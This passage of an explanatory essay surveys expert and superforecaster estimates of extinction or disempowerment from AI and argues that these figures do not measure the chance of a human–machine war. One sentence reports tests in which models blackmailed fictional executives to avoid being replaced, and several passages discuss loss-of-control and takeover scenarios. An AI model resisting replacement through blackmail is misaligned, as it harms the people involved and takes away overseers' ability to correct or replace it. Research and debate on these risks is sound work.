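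The wording of the question affected the estimates. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups probably didn't hold very different views. Naming a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

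Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part, though checks for bias found nothing that would change the results much. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Studying the risks may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have studied them more.

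The results of earlier surveys also vary with the wording of the questions. In a 2019 survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The estimates depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered a slightly modified version of the question about AI advances.

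Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, "take actions to attain power". Machines that don't seek power would be unlikely to fight humans, so many respondents evidently doubted one of the conditions for a human–machine war. They answered in 2023, before Anthropic's tests in which models blackmailed fictional executives to avoid being replaced.

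### Experts against superforecasters

To get better estimates of dangers to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds, with money for good arguments. Some were experts on the dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had proved unusually accurate about events up to two years ahead. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Grace and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

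| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 20% | 9% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | 6% | 1% |
| **Extinction caused by AI** | 3% | 0.38% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the experts on AI thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out of the study, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

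*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13 per cent chance. But they gave nuclear weapons only about a 0.07 per cent chance of causing extinction. Dividing one median by another is rough, but it suggests that they gave a nuclear catastrophe about a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and an AI catastrophe about 18 per cent. Like RAND, they apparently thought that nuclear war would leave survivors, whereas an AI might go after any survivors.

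Very small probabilities are hard to put into numbers. In a related study, members of the public gave almost a million times lower estimates of the chance of extinction by AI when they were first shown examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has measured by how much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability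 of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

These misses do not show that the experts are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and people's accuracy was unrelated to their views on extinction. But the superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on their expecting slow progress. They more than quadrupled it, to over 1.5 per cent, when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Faster progress should therefore have raised their estimate towards the experts' 3 per cent, but not all the way.

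In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that their median estimates were 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow. The estimates rose to 5 and 10 per cent if AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave more than 7 billion people alive.

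### The estimates of well-known individuals

Public figures disagree far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage, above 80. Among the pioneers of modern AI, it lists Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, and Yann LeCun below 0.01. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is at 10 to 25 per cent.

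The people on the list were answering different questions. The figure for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, 46 per cent, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent. Others were estimating the chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of control, and some gave no date.

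Experts may disagree partly because some are less familiar with AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the field's main ideas. Learning more about those ideas might raise their estimates, but it would not end the disagreement, because Bengio, Yampolskiy and LeCun all know the arguments well and still disagree.

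### Why these are not estimates of war

None of these surveys asked how likely a human–machine war is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides feared AI catastrophes into those in which people use AI as a weapon and those in which they lose control of it. Only loss of control could lead to a human–machine war, but people might also lose control without a war, if the machines won too quickly for anybody to fight back or people gradually handed over power. An estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment covers all these possibilities together.

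An estimate of the chance of extinction by AI also leaves out every war that humanity survives, including civil wars among people over AI. A person could consistently put the chance of a human–machine war this century at 30 per cent and the chance of extinction by AI at 1 per cent, if they expected people to win or the two sides to settle. The estimate sets an upper limit on the chance of mutual extermination in which machines kill all humans, since that is one form of extinction by AI, but it sets no upper limit on the chance of war.

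The institute's 2026 panel came closest to asking about fighting. Experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. They most often expected the cause to be faults in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But these forecasts would also count a military system that killed 50 people by mistake, which would not be a war. A survey about human–machine war would have to specify a death toll, count only cases in which the machines pursued aims no commander had given them, and include separate questions about whether people and machines would survive.
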